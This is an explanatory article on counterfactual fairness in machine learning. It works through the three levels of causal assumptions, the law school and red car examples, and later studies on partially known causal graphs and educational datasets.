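# The three levels of counterfactual fairness in predictive models: how they work and what they cost

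## What is counterfactual fairness, and what must a predictor do to satisfy it?

A machine learning model is counterfactually fair if its prediction about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or the other sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) introduced this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness*, along with three ways to build a predictor that meets it. They call these levels because each rests on stronger assumptions about cause and effect than the one below it.

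Lenders, insurers and police forces use models that learn from past records, which reflect past discrimination. A model that fits those records closely tends to reproduce that discrimination. Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness, most of which compare how often members of different groups receive a given prediction. Counterfactual fairness instead compares the prediction a person receives with the one that same person would have received had they belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, so the criterion needs a causal model, an explicit account of which facts about a person influence which others.

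### The law school problem

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the criterion with data on American law students, which many later papers have also used. The Law School Admission Council, the nonprofit behind the LSAT entrance exam, gathered the data in the 1990s. According to Wightman's *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (1998), it did so because of rumors that very few law graduates of color passed the bar exam. The rumors had applicants wondering whether a legal education was worth the time and money, and nobody had national figures to check them. The council invited 172 schools, and 163 took part. About 40,000 students entered law school in the fall of 1991, and 27,478 of them agreed to the release of their grades and exam results. Wightman found that students of color had started with markedly lower LSAT scores and undergraduate grades than white students, but that 85 percent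 of the students of color who took the bar exam eventually passed it.

Fairness researchers work with a smaller extract that covers 21,790 students at the 163 schools and records each student's race, sex, LSAT score, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and first-year average in law school. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists two uses for the data: predicting who passes the bar and predicting the first-year average. Kusner and colleagues chose the first-year average, a standardized score that runs from −3.35 to 3.48, so a typical student scores close to zero.

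Suppose a law school admissions office wants to predict an applicant's first-year average. That average is the outcome, Y, and the model's estimate of it is the prediction, Ŷ. The features, X, are the applicant's LSAT score and GPA. The protected attributes, A, are race and sex, which must not influence the prediction. But race and sex may have affected the LSAT score and GPA long before the applicant applied. On a poster, Kusner and colleagues list some of the ways this can happen: a shortage of teachers from minority groups, differences in class placement, and teachers who assume that a minority pupil has behavior problems. Law school grades may be distorted in similar ways, which would make the outcome in the training data suspect too.

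An ordinary statistician would ignore all this and fit a model to all the available data, including race and sex. Kusner and colleagues call this model the Full predictor. A more cautious office might delete race and sex and keep only the LSAT score and the GPA. This approach is called fairness through unawareness, or unawareness for short, and under it an algorithm counts as fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use the protected attributes. But if race has influenced LSAT scores, the predictions of a model that uses those scores still depend on race.

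Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in every protected group, whatever inputs the model uses. For an attribute with two values, this means P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). An admissions model satisfies it if, for every mark, equal shares of Black and white applicants have a predicted average above that mark. Checking this requires only the predictions and the group labels, not a causal model.

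### Causal models and what-if questions

Kusner and colleagues take their notion of cause from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In his framework, a structural causal model consists of observed variables, such as race, GPA and LSAT score, together with latent variables and equations. The latent variables, written U, are unrecorded background factors that no observed variable causes. Each observed variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and the background factors.

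The equations form a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and this graph must contain no loops. A descendant of A is any variable reachable from A by following the arrows. If race influences undergraduate grades and grades influence the LSAT score, then both are descendants of race, even if race has no direct effect on the LSAT score.

To find a variable's effect, one intervenes on it by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) stress that this is very different from selecting people who already have that value. If some other factor influences both A and Y, people with A = a will also differ from everyone else in that factor, so comparing groups will mix its influence on Y with A's. Intervening on A isolates A's effect, much as random assignment isolates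 a treatment's effect in a medical trial.

A counterfactual is the result of an intervention for a particular person about whom something is already known. Computing it takes three steps. Abduction works backward from the person's observed data to the background factors that must have produced them. The action step replaces the equation for the protected attribute with the hypothetical value. Prediction runs the equations forward with those background factors to see what the other variables would have been.

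*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) gives a small example about a man named Bob. His income I, on an arbitrary scale, depends on his nationality N (coded 0 or 1) through the equation I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where U stands for everything about his income that his nationality does not account for. Bob has N = 1 and I = 0.9, so abduction gives U = 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Keeping U fixed and changing N to 0 gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is the income Bob would have had if he were of the other nationality.

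A different graph or formula would have given Bob a different counterfactual income, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the equation. Loftus and colleagues point out that data cannot fully determine which equations are right, because many sets of equations fit the same observations equally well.

### The definition

Write Ŷₐ(U) for the prediction that a person with background factors U would receive if an intervention set the protected attribute to a. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every value a of the protected attribute,

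P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for all y and for every other value a′ that the attribute can take.

Suppose an applicant has race a and record x. These facts appear after the vertical bar on both sides of the equation because abduction starts from them in both cases. On the left, the applicant's race is unchanged. On the right, race changes to a′, the causal model's equations give the resulting GPA and LSAT score, and the predictor uses the altered record. The two predictions must be the same. Changing the race in the file but keeping the old scores would be a mistake, because the scores might also have been different if the applicant's race had been.

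The equation compares probabilities because a record rarely determines a person's background factors exactly. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), who still build on the 2017 definition in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, give the example of a student whose homework marks depend on ability, gender, and luck, such as a distracting neighbor. They recover the student's ability from the record, set the gender, and draw a new record at random from those that a student of that ability and gender might have had. Their predictor is fair if its predictions from such draws have the same distribution whichever gender they set.

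Kusner and colleagues stress that counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals. It compares a person's prediction with the one that same person would have received if their protected attribute A had been different, rather than comparing two people with the same features. For example, let A be 0 or 1, let X = A + U, and let the predictor be Ŷ = U. If two people both have X = 3, the one with A = 0 must have U = 3 and gets a prediction of 3, while the one with A = 1 must have U = 2 and gets a prediction of 2. This predictor is counterfactually fair, even though giving different predictions to people with identical features looks like discrimination. If either person's A had been different, their X would have changed with it, but their U, and therefore their prediction, would have stayed the same.

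For the same reason, equal averages are not enough to satisfy the definition. A weaker definition could require only that predictions be the same on average whether an intervention sets everyone's race to a or to a′. Loftus and colleagues describe a case that passes this test but is grossly unfair. Half of the population gets a favorable prediction if A = 1 and an unfavorable one if A = 0, and the other half gets the reverse. The overall rate of favorable predictions is one half under either intervention, but changing any person's race would flip their prediction.

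Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that the formula is not truly individual, because it equates two probability distributions, while an individual criterion would require the two predictions to be equal for each value of the background factors. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, defends the wording, which he helped to write. He wanted the observed A and X in the formula to make clear that a fair predictor may take both into account. He argues that the two versions differ only in contrived cases, such as when the predictor adds a separate random number in each world. They coincide for any predictor that is a fixed function of the background factors, which is the kind Kusner and colleagues set out to build. Silva seems to be right on this point, at least in practice.

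The definition also leaves open which attributes deserve protection. Silva calls this a value judgment that people must make before any computation begins. The definition doesn't require accurate predictions either. A predictor that tosses a coin for each applicant is counterfactually fair, since race has no effect on the coin. Silva describes the criterion as a constraint on which information a predictor may use. Within that constraint, a modeler can make the predictions as accurate as possible.

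### A sufficient condition

Kusner and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A. This avoids the laborious task of checking the equation for every applicant and every alternative race.

To prove this, let W be any variable that is not a descendant of A. Abduction yields the same distribution of background factors on both sides of the definition because it starts from the same observed facts. The action step changes only the equation for A. Since A is not an ancestor of W, that equation is not used to compute W, so W has the same distribution whether A is set to a or to a′. The same holds for several such variables taken together, and therefore for anything computed from them, including Ŷ.

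*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) restates the idea in terms of the graph, where no causal path runs from A to the prediction if every input is a non-descendant of A. The lemma is useful because the background factors U are non-descendants of A. Even if race has affected every recorded feature, a predictor may still use U, provided that someone can work out U for a given applicant. Any function of U qualifies, so one can look for the function that predicts Y best.

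The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor can use a descendant of A and still be fair if A's influence cancels out along the way. Kusner and colleagues warn that this will not happen in general, but it does happen in the example they use to introduce the subject.

### The red car

An insurance company wants to predict the accident rates of car owners. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The company can see a car's color but not how aggressive its driver is. Members of a certain racial group also drive red cars more often than other people, although they are no more aggressive and no more likely to have accidents. Should the company use the color of the car to predict accident rates?

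Kusner and colleagues work this out in general algebra, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Let A be −1/2 or +1/2 with equal chance, to mark the two groups. Let U be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of A. Let X measure the preference for red cars and Y the accident rate relative to the average, and suppose that

X = 2A + U and Y = 3U.

The arrows run from A to X, from U to X and from U to Y. None leads from A to Y.

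An unaware company regresses Y on X alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3, because X and Y share only U, and the variance of X is 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 2. So the slope is 3/2, and the company predicts Ŷ = 1.5X.

For a driver with A = +1/2 and X = 2, abduction gives U = 2 − 1 = 1, which means a true accident rate of Y = 3. The company predicts 1.5 × 2 = 3, which happens to be right. The action step sets A to −1/2. With the same U, the preference for red becomes X = −1 + 1 = 0. The driver is as aggressive as before and has as many accidents, but the predicted accident rate falls from 3 to 0 because of the change of race. Unawareness has produced a counterfactually unfair predictor even though accident rates do not differ by race. The predictor also violates demographic parity, because its mean prediction is 1.5 for one group and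 −1.5 for the other, although both have a mean accident rate of 0.

A company that fits the Full predictor regresses Y on both X and A. The two coefficients must satisfy 2λ_X + ½λ_A = 3 and ½λ_X + ¼λ_A = 0, where λ_X is the weight on X and λ_A the weight on A. The solution is λ_X = 3 and λ_A = −6, so the prediction is

Ŷ = 3X − 6A.

For the driver, this gives 3 × 2 − 6 × 1/2 = 3 in the actual world and 3 × 0 + 6 × 1/2 = 3 in the counterfactual world.

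| | Actual world (A = +1/2) | Counterfactual world (A = −1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness, U | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for red, X | 2 | 0 |
| True accident rate, Y | 3 | 3 |
| Unaware prediction, 1.5X | 3 | 0 |
| Full prediction, 3X − 6A | 3 | 3 |

Rewriting the formula as 3X − 6A = 3(X − 2A) = 3U shows why. A red car may indicate an aggressive driver or a member of the group that likes red cars. Without A, nothing distinguishes the two, and least squares gives a slope halfway between 0 and the correct 3. Including the protected attribute A lets the regression subtract 2A, the part of the preference for red that comes from group membership. This cancels A's influence on X and leaves aggressiveness, the only thing that should count.

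Silva concludes that a fair predictor should normally use the protected attribute indirectly, to infer U. He calls unawareness "a silly concept." In the red car world, fairness does not reduce accuracy. The Full predictor makes no errors, while the unaware one has a root mean squared error (RMSE, the typical size of an error) of about 2.1.

That result depends on the missing arrow from A to Y. Kusner and colleagues add a variant in which a university predicts how successful its students will be after graduation, and gender discrimination affects both their grades and their later success. If X is still 2A + U but Y = 3U + 2A, the regression on X and A gives Ŷ = 3X − 4A, which equals 3U + 2A. A student with U = 1 gets a prediction of 4 in one world and 2 in the other. The predictor is unfair because it is perfectly accurate and so reproduces the effect of discrimination on the outcome. The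 best fair predictor built on U is 3U, which gives this student 3 in both worlds and misses the true value by 1 for every student.

Police data cause a similar problem in another of the paper's examples. Segregated housing links race to neighborhood, and heavier policing in some neighborhoods leads to more arrests there, so a regression of arrests on neighborhood and race passes the influence of race on to its predictions.

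Whether adding A helps or harms therefore depends on the causal graph, and the same regression can be fair under one graph and unfair under another. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex influence GPA, LSAT score and first-year average, the three academic measures in the law school data. If they are right, the law school case is much closer to the university example than to the red car example, and neither the Full predictor nor unawareness is counterfactually fair.

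### Three levels of assumptions

By Lemma 1, the admissions office needs inputs that race and sex have not influenced. The levels differ in where those inputs come from and how much one has to assume to get them. Level 1 uses only recorded facts, while Levels 2 and 3 reconstruct background factors from an applicant's record. That reconstruction is a form of abduction and requires the applicant's race and sex, just as the insurer needed A to recover U. Generali Lince and colleagues, who work at Level 2, therefore assume that the protected attribute is available both when they train a model and when they use it.

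| | What it assumes | What it feeds the predictor | Is A needed at prediction time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Which observed features are descendants of A, and nothing further | Observed features that are not descendants of A | No |
| Level 2 | Latent variables that influence the features with some randomness | What the person's features and A reveal about the latent variables | Yes, to infer the latent variables |
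| Level 3 | Equations that fix each feature exactly from its causes and an error term | The error terms: what is left of each feature after subtracting what A predicts | Yes, to do the subtraction |

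## What does Level 1 allow a predictor to use?

To build a Level 1 predictor, a modeler decides which recorded features are descendants of A, deletes A and its descendants, and trains a model on the remaining features. The model can be of any kind, because Lemma 1 applies to every function of non-descendants.

To build a Level 1 predictor, the modeler needs only what Kusner and colleagues call a "partial causal ordering", which here means knowing which features lie downstream of A. The modeler doesn't need to know how strongly A affects a feature, because any effect excludes it, or how the remaining features influence one another or the outcome. Level 1 requires no equations, latent variables or counterfactual calculations. Two analysts who disagree about whether GPA influences the LSAT score will build the same Level 1 predictor as long as they agree that race influences both.

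Level 1 may leave a predictor with little to use. Race and sex are set at birth, and most of what a school, bank or employer records about an adult happens later, so it may depend on them. Kusner and colleagues expect that many problems will offer "few, if any" usable features. In the law school data they find none, since both the LSAT score and GPA count as descendants of race and sex. A model with no inputs can only give every applicant the same score, and the one that minimizes squared error on the training data is the average first-year mark. This predictor is counterfactually fair, but it can't help an admissions office choose among applicants.

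### How Level 1 differs from unawareness

Both methods delete the protected attributes, but unawareness stops there. Suppose a school predicts a pupil's grade Y from weekly study time S and the mother's education M. The protected attribute A is sex, which influences study time:

A → S → Y ← M

An unaware model can use both S and M, but a Level 1 model can use only M. For example, let A be −1/2 or +1/2 with equal chance, S = A + U and Y = S + M, where U is everything else that affects study time and has mean 0 and variance 1. A, U and M are independent. The unaware model predicts Ŷ = S + M and makes no errors, but changing a pupil's sex changes the prediction by 1. The Level 1 model predicts Ŷ = M, which doesn't change with the pupil's sex, but its RMSE is √1.25, or about 1.12.

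A fair predictor could avoid most of that loss. U accounts for 80 percent of the variance in study time, and sex does not influence U. The predictor M + U would also be fair, with an RMSE of only 0.5. It is not available at Level 1 because nobody recorded U, and calculating U from S and A requires an equation for study time.

Level 1 and unawareness keep the same features only when A influences none of them. Silva calls the two methods diametrically opposed and is puzzled that Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) ran unawareness but called it Level 1.

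### Ancestors of a protected attribute

A mother's race influences her child's race, so it is an ancestor of the child's race rather than a descendant. Level 1 therefore allows the mother's race as an input if the applicant's race is the only protected attribute. Because an applicant's race usually matches the mother's, such a predictor could give Black and white applicants very different scores and still satisfy the definition.

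Kusner and colleagues discussed this case in 2017 and argued that if the result seems wrong, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the definition. They wrote that one should typically expect A to be "closed under ancestral relationships", meaning that the causes of a protected attribute are protected too. Adding the mother's race to A can also exclude other features from Level 1. If her race has affected the family's income, income becomes a descendant of A and the predictor can't use it, even if the applicant's own race never influenced it.

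Some later authors took closure for a rule, and Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) called it an explicit requirement. Silva replies that it never was one. He recalls that the paragraph came out of a discussion with conference reviewers, and he takes responsibility for its confusing presentation. He thinks a better heading would have stated that counterfactual fairness allows the use of ancestors of A. In his view, closure makes sense only in some cases, and a modeler who has seen the causal graph may add some ancestors to A, or none. The 2017 text supports him, since it begins by allowing the use of an unprotected parent. But this means the definition doesn't settle how to treat the mother's race, so the admissions office has to decide.

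### When the causal graph is only partly known

Often nobody can draw the whole causal graph with confidence. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from data, commonly by testing which variables are independent once others are held fixed. Several graphs can fit the same test results, so the output is usually a graph with arrowheads on only some of its links. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to apply Level 1 to such a graph.

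A feature is a definite descendant of A if it descends from A in every graph that fits the data and any background knowledge. It is a definite non-descendant if it descends from A in none of those graphs, and a possible descendant otherwise.

Suppose a bank wants to protect marital status. The data link marital status to a customer's job and to having a housing loan, but do not show which way either influence runs. The job and the loan have no direct link to each other, and both have arrows into the account balance. To classify a feature such as the balance, the method of Zuo and colleagues goes through these steps:

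1. Look for paths from A to the feature that could run forward all the way, with no arrow pointing back. If there are none, the feature is a definite non-descendant.
2. Otherwise, collect the neighbors of A through which such paths leave, ignoring any path that has a shortcut.
3. If A has an arrow into one of these neighbors, or if two of them have no link to each other, the feature is a definite descendant. If neither holds, it is a possible descendant.

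In the example, the job and the loan are both linked to marital status but not to each other. They cannot both be causes of it, because two unlinked causes of a common effect leave a recognizable pattern in the data, and the algorithm would have drawn the arrowheads. Marital status must therefore influence at least one of them, and through it the balance. This makes the balance a definite descendant of marital status, while the job and the loan are only possible descendants. Background knowledge can settle the uncertain cases. If the bank knows that jobs influence marital status, then marital status must influence the loan, since otherwise it would again have two unlinked causes. The predictor can then use the job but not the loan.

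Zuo and colleagues build two predictors from this classification. Fair uses only the definite non-descendants. FairRelax adds the possible descendants, accepting some unfairness in return for accuracy. If nothing in the graph influences A, every line touching A must point away from it and no feature remains in doubt. Both predictors then use the same features, which are exactly those the method would select from the true graph. Zuo and colleagues defend the assumption that nothing influences A partly by citing the 2017 paragraph on ancestral closure. The assumption is easy to accept for sex, but not for marital status, which depends on age.

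The researchers tested the predictors on simulated data from random linear models, 100 for each size of graph. They measured unfairness as the average change in a person's prediction when A changes. These are the results for graphs with ten variables:

| Predictor | Unfairness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Unaware | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Level 1 with the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
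| Fair | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from Level 1 itself, and not knowing the whole graph adds little. In about 10 of the 100 graphs, almost every variable was a descendant of A, which raised the average error.

Zuo and colleagues derived the partly directed graph for these results from the true one. When an algorithm had to learn the graph from the simulated data, the unfairness of Fair rose from 0 to 0.079, compared with 0.203 for the unaware predictor. A misplaced arrow in the learned graph can lead Fair to use a descendant of the protected attribute.

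The later paper *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) tries to reduce such errors by learning less of the graph. Its method sorts the variables into clusters and learns only the links between clusters, which takes far fewer independence tests. However, the method aims for interventional fairness, a group-level criterion that does not compare a person with their own counterfactual.

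In *Local Causal Discovery with Background Knowledge*, Zheng, Liu and He (2024) keep counterfactual fairness as their criterion and learn only the part of the graph around A. They count a feature as a definite non-descendant if it is independent of A once A's known causes are held fixed. In their ten-variable simulations, this cut unfairness to 0.012, compared with 0.058 for Fair, but raised RMSE from 0.518 to 0.590.

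Zheng and colleagues also ran both methods on records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with marital status as the protected attribute. The results differed on four features: the customer's job, the month of the call, the number of calls in the campaign and the number of days since a call in an earlier campaign. Their method classified all four as descendants of marital status, while the older method classified them as non-descendants. They argue that marital status can plausibly influence a person's job, which seems reasonable, but it is harder to see how it could influence the month in which the bank called. Both methods assume that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables and that selection bias has not distorted the sample.

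### Level 1 on educational data

*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) applies Level 1 to three sets of student records. One comes from the Open University in England, with disability as the protected attribute and the final result of a module as the outcome. The other two cover mathematics and Portuguese classes at two Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as the protected attribute and the final grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, as the outcome. The paper uses Level 2 for the law school data.

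Level 1 removed only disability and the student's highest previous qualification from the Open University data. That left gender, age band, the deprivation index of the student's neighborhood and the number of credits studied. Level 1 removed many more features from the mathematics data: study time, free time, going out, weekday and weekend drinking, family support, paid extra classes, absences and the grades from the first two periods of the year. It removed the same features from the Portuguese data, except family support and paid classes. It did not remove background facts such as the parents' education from either of these two datasets.

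Kim and Kim compared the fair models with a Full predictor and an unaware one, using linear or logistic regression, a neural network, and two methods based on decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). They measured fairness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. The accuracy figures below are for linear regression, except in the Open University row, which uses logistic regression. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a successful student above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would score 0.5 and higher is better.

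| Data (number of students) | Distance: Full / unaware / fair | Accuracy: Full / unaware / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, Level 2 (20,798) | 1.034 / 0.469 / 0.129 | RMSE 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.90 |
| Open University, Level 1 (32,593) | 0.072 / 0.034 / 0.034 | AUROC 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
| Mathematics, Level 1 (395) | 0.725 / 0.736 / 0.116 | RMSE 2.03 / 2.01 / 4.17 |
| Portuguese, Level 1 (649) | 0.753 / 0.634 / 0.105 | RMSE 1.20 / 1.19 / 2.82 |

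The fair model also did better on a second distance measure on every dataset. But both measures compare predictions for different groups of students, which is closer to testing demographic parity than counterfactual fairness. A Level 1 predictor is counterfactually fair by construction as long as the causal graphs are right, so it doesn't need such a test. A small distance between groups does not correct for errors in the graphs.

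The errors on the secondary school data more than doubled, and more flexible models did not help. The random forest's RMSE in mathematics rose from 1.68 to 4.13. The loss of the two earlier grades is a likelier cause than gender. Kim and Kim infer that performance depends heavily on gender, but their unaware model drops gender and loses no accuracy. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, notes that the final grade correlates strongly with the two earlier grades and is harder to predict without them, though such a prediction is much more useful.

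Zuo and colleagues had used the same mathematics data, but they gave no model the earlier grades and predicted the average of all three grades instead. Level 1 then barely reduced accuracy. The RMSE was 3.49 for the Full predictor, 3.48 for the unaware one and 3.51 for Fair, while unfairness was 0.761 for Full, 0.250 for the unaware predictor and 0 for Fair. How much accuracy Level 1 loses on these data depends mostly on whether the models it is compared with can use the earlier grades.

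Kim and Kim took their causal orderings from LiNGAM, a discovery algorithm, without arguing for them. LiNGAM assumes linear relationships, continuous variables and non-Gaussian noise, but many of the features are categories or yes-or-no answers. They then deleted every link with a weight below 0.1. In the Open University data, this cutoff happened to remove an arrow from gender to age, which cannot be right. The same cutoff could also remove a real but weak influence, which could let a descendant of A into the model. They also dropped features with no links to the rest of the graph, although Level 1 would have allowed those features.

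In the mathematics data, the choice of algorithm greatly affects which features a predictor can use. Kim and Kim found eight descendants of gender, not counting the earlier grades. Zuo and colleagues used a different algorithm, assumed that nothing influences sex, and found only four: study time, going out, and weekday and weekend drinking. A school could therefore use a pupil's absences to predict grades under Zuo and colleagues' results but not under Kim and Kim's.

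## How does Level 2 predict from a variable nobody observed?

In the study-time example, the Level 1 predictor could not use study time at all, although sex accounted for only a fifth of its variation. Level 2 is meant to recover the rest of that variation. The modeler assumes that a latent variable influences the features and is not itself influenced by A, infers its likely values for each person, and predicts from those. The inference is uncertain because Level 2 also assumes that chance affects the features.

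### The law school model

Kusner and colleagues postulate a single latent variable, a student's knowledge K. Together with race R and sex S, it influences the GPA, the LSAT score and the first-year average (FYA):

K ~ N(0, 1)

GPA ~ N(b_G + w_GK·K + w_GR·R + w_GS·S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK·K + w_LR·R + w_LS·S))

FYA ~ N(w_FK·K + w_FR·R + w_FS·S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and N(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.

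The first line sets K's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, because nobody has measured K and it has no natural units. Neither R nor S appears in this line, so K has the same distribution in every racial group and in both sexes. The predictor's fairness depends on this assumption, which also implies that any difference between the groups' average scores must come from the coefficients on race and sex.

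In the GPA equation, b_G is a baseline and w_GK is the number of grade points a student gains per unit of K. The weights w_GR and w_GS shift the expected GPA by amounts that depend on race and sex, respectively. The fitted weights for sex are 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, so a man's expected GPA would be 0.13 higher if he were a woman with the same K. σ_G is the spread of GPAs among students with the same K, race and sex.

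The LSAT equation uses a Poisson distribution, which describes counts, such as the number of questions a student answers correctly. The exponential function keeps the expected score positive and makes the effects multiply, so adding 0.1 to the sum in brackets always raises the expected score by about 10.5 percent. The equation has no σ_L because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. The weights for men and women are both 1.1, so sex makes almost no difference. The equation for the first-year average has no baseline and a fixed standard deviation of 1, presumably because that score is already standardized.

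Kusner and colleagues estimate the coefficients and K together in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. The evidence for K is that the three scores tend to rise and fall together among students of the same race and sex.

The first-year average helps determine the coefficients. In a simplified version where all three equations are linear, suppose the GPA and LSAT score have a covariance of 0.20 within groups. They share only K, so 0.20 is the product of their weights on K, which could be 0.4 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 1. If the first-year average has a covariance of 0.12 with the GPA and 0.15 with the LSAT score, the weights must be 0.4 for the GPA, 0.5 for the LSAT score and 0.3 for the first-year average, or the same numbers with every sign reversed.

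A conference reviewer of the paper by Kusner and colleagues asked whether this needs a Bayesian model, and suggested subtracting the effects of race and sex from the three scores and taking the first principal component of the remainders, which is the weighted sum that varies most from student to student. This would probably rank the students in much the same way. However, it uses the first-year average, which applicants do not yet have, and it does not measure how uncertain a student's K is.

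### The FairLearning algorithm

Kusner and colleagues call their procedure for training a predictor FairLearning. It takes the fitted causal model as given. For the law school data, it has these steps:

1. For each student in the training data, draw m values of K from the distribution P(K | GPA, LSAT, R, S).
2. Replace the student's row in the data with m rows. Each has the same first-year average but a different draw of K.
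3. Train a model on the enlarged dataset to predict the first-year average from K and any observed non-descendants of A. The law school data contain none, so K is the only input.
4. For a new applicant, find the distribution of K from their GPA, LSAT score, race and sex. Report the average of the trained model's predictions over that distribution.

Taking 100 draws for each student would expand a training set of 17,432 students, 80 percent of the data, to about 1.74 million rows.

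The distribution in the first step follows from Bayes' rule:

P(K | GPA, LSAT, R, S) ∝ P(K) × P(GPA | K, R, S) × P(LSAT | K, R, S)

A value of K is likely if it is common among students and would make this student's GPA and LSAT score unsurprising for someone of their race and sex. Calculating this likelihood means multiplying normal and Poisson terms, and the result has no convenient formula. FairLearning therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random among the possible values of K and visits each in proportion to its probability.

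The first-year average helped to fit the model but does not appear in this formula. Kusner and colleagues explain that one can use the outcome to learn the causal model but not as evidence about an individual, because it will not be available at prediction time. If the draws of K for past students reflected their first-year averages, K would already contain part of the outcome that the predictor is trained to predict. The predictor would then rely on K too heavily and be less accurate for applicants, whose K has to come from the GPA and LSAT score alone.

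Generali Lince and colleagues refit the same law school model and set each student's K to its average value given the student's GPA, LSAT score, race, sex and first-year average. An admissions office could not do this for an applicant, who has no first-year average yet. Their results for Fair K, the Level 2 predictor, therefore describe students whose outcomes are already known.

FairLearning also loses accuracy because it trains on separate draws of U. Suppose there is one feature, X = U + noise, where U has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the outcome is Y = U. Given X, the draws of U have a mean of 0.8X and a variance of 0.2. Because they are noisy estimates of the true U, regressing Y on them gives a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. Averaging over the draws for a new person then gives a prediction of 0.8 × 0.8X = 0.64X. The best prediction is 0.8X, so the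 estimate has been shrunk twice, and the RMSE is 0.48 instead of 0.45. Training on each person's average U would avoid this.

Chiappa's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) proposes learning the latent variables and the outcome in a single model. It suggests that this could be preferable to FairLearning's approach, which trains a separate predictor on samples of the latent variables. Chiappa's method still averages its predictions over such samples.

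### Is the reported average counterfactually fair?

By Lemma 1, any function of K is counterfactually fair. But K is unobserved, so each applicant's prediction is an average over likely values of K, which the office computes from their GPA, LSAT score, race and sex. Race influences both scores, so this average is fair only if the influence of race cancels out.

It does not always cancel out. Suppose the example above has two groups, and X is the sum of an effect of A, the latent variable U and noise. U has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. This could happen if group 1's schools grade less consistently. The office knows the effect of A and subtracts it, which leaves a residual of U plus noise. For simplicity, suppose the office wants to predict U itself.

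The average value of U for an applicant is the residual divided by the sum of 1 and the noise variance. That is 0.8 times the residual in group 0 and 0.5 times the residual in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.5 | 1 |
| Estimate for an applicant with a residual of 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all estimates | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of all estimates | 0.89 | 0.71 |
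| Share of applicants with an estimate above 1 | 13% | 8% |
| Share of applicants whose true U is above 1 | 16% | 16% |

The estimates for group 1 lie closer to the average because its records contain less information about U. A school that admits everyone with an estimate above 1 would take 13 percent of group 0 and 8 percent of group 1, although equal shares of both groups have a U that high. The same effect helps group 1 at the bottom of the scale, where only 8 percent of its members have an estimate below −1, compared with 13 percent of group 0.

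These figures compare groups, but counterfactual fairness compares the same person in the actual world and a counterfactual one. For example, a member of group 0 with a residual of 1 has an estimate of 0.8, because on average 0.8 of that residual is U and 0.2 is noise. To check counterfactual fairness, we need to know what the estimate would have been if this person had belonged to group 1.

The answer depends on what happens to the noise. Suppose first that the person's luck stays the same but has twice the effect in group 1, where the noise has twice the spread. The noise is then 0.4 on average, the residual is 1.2, and the estimate is half the residual, or 0.6.

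One can also draw new noise in each world, as Generali Lince and colleagues do. They regard this as the natural reading of Level 2 because it averages out accidents that affected one record. A person's prediction can then change even if their group does not. The new noise averages 0, so the expected residual is 0.8 in both worlds. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in group 0 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 in group 1.

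| Treatment of the noise | Expected estimate in group 0 | Expected estimate in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same luck in both worlds | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| New noise in each world | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Either way, a change of group changes the prediction, so the reported average violates the definition even though the causal model is exactly right.

In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues accept that if A and X do not determine U exactly, the inferred distribution of U will typically depend on A, and so will a prediction that averages over that distribution. They reply that this dependence arises when comparing different individuals, not within an individual.

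That reply deals with the gap between 13 and 8 percent, but not with the change from 0.80 to 0.60, which concerns a single applicant. The reply works for a prediction that depends directly on U. If the office could use what it inferred about U from the applicant's real record in the other world, the average would stay the same, because U does not change. But in the other world the office would have a different record, so its formula would give a different result. If Ŷ is the number the applicant receives, averaging over an uncertain latent variable can make a fair predictor unfair.

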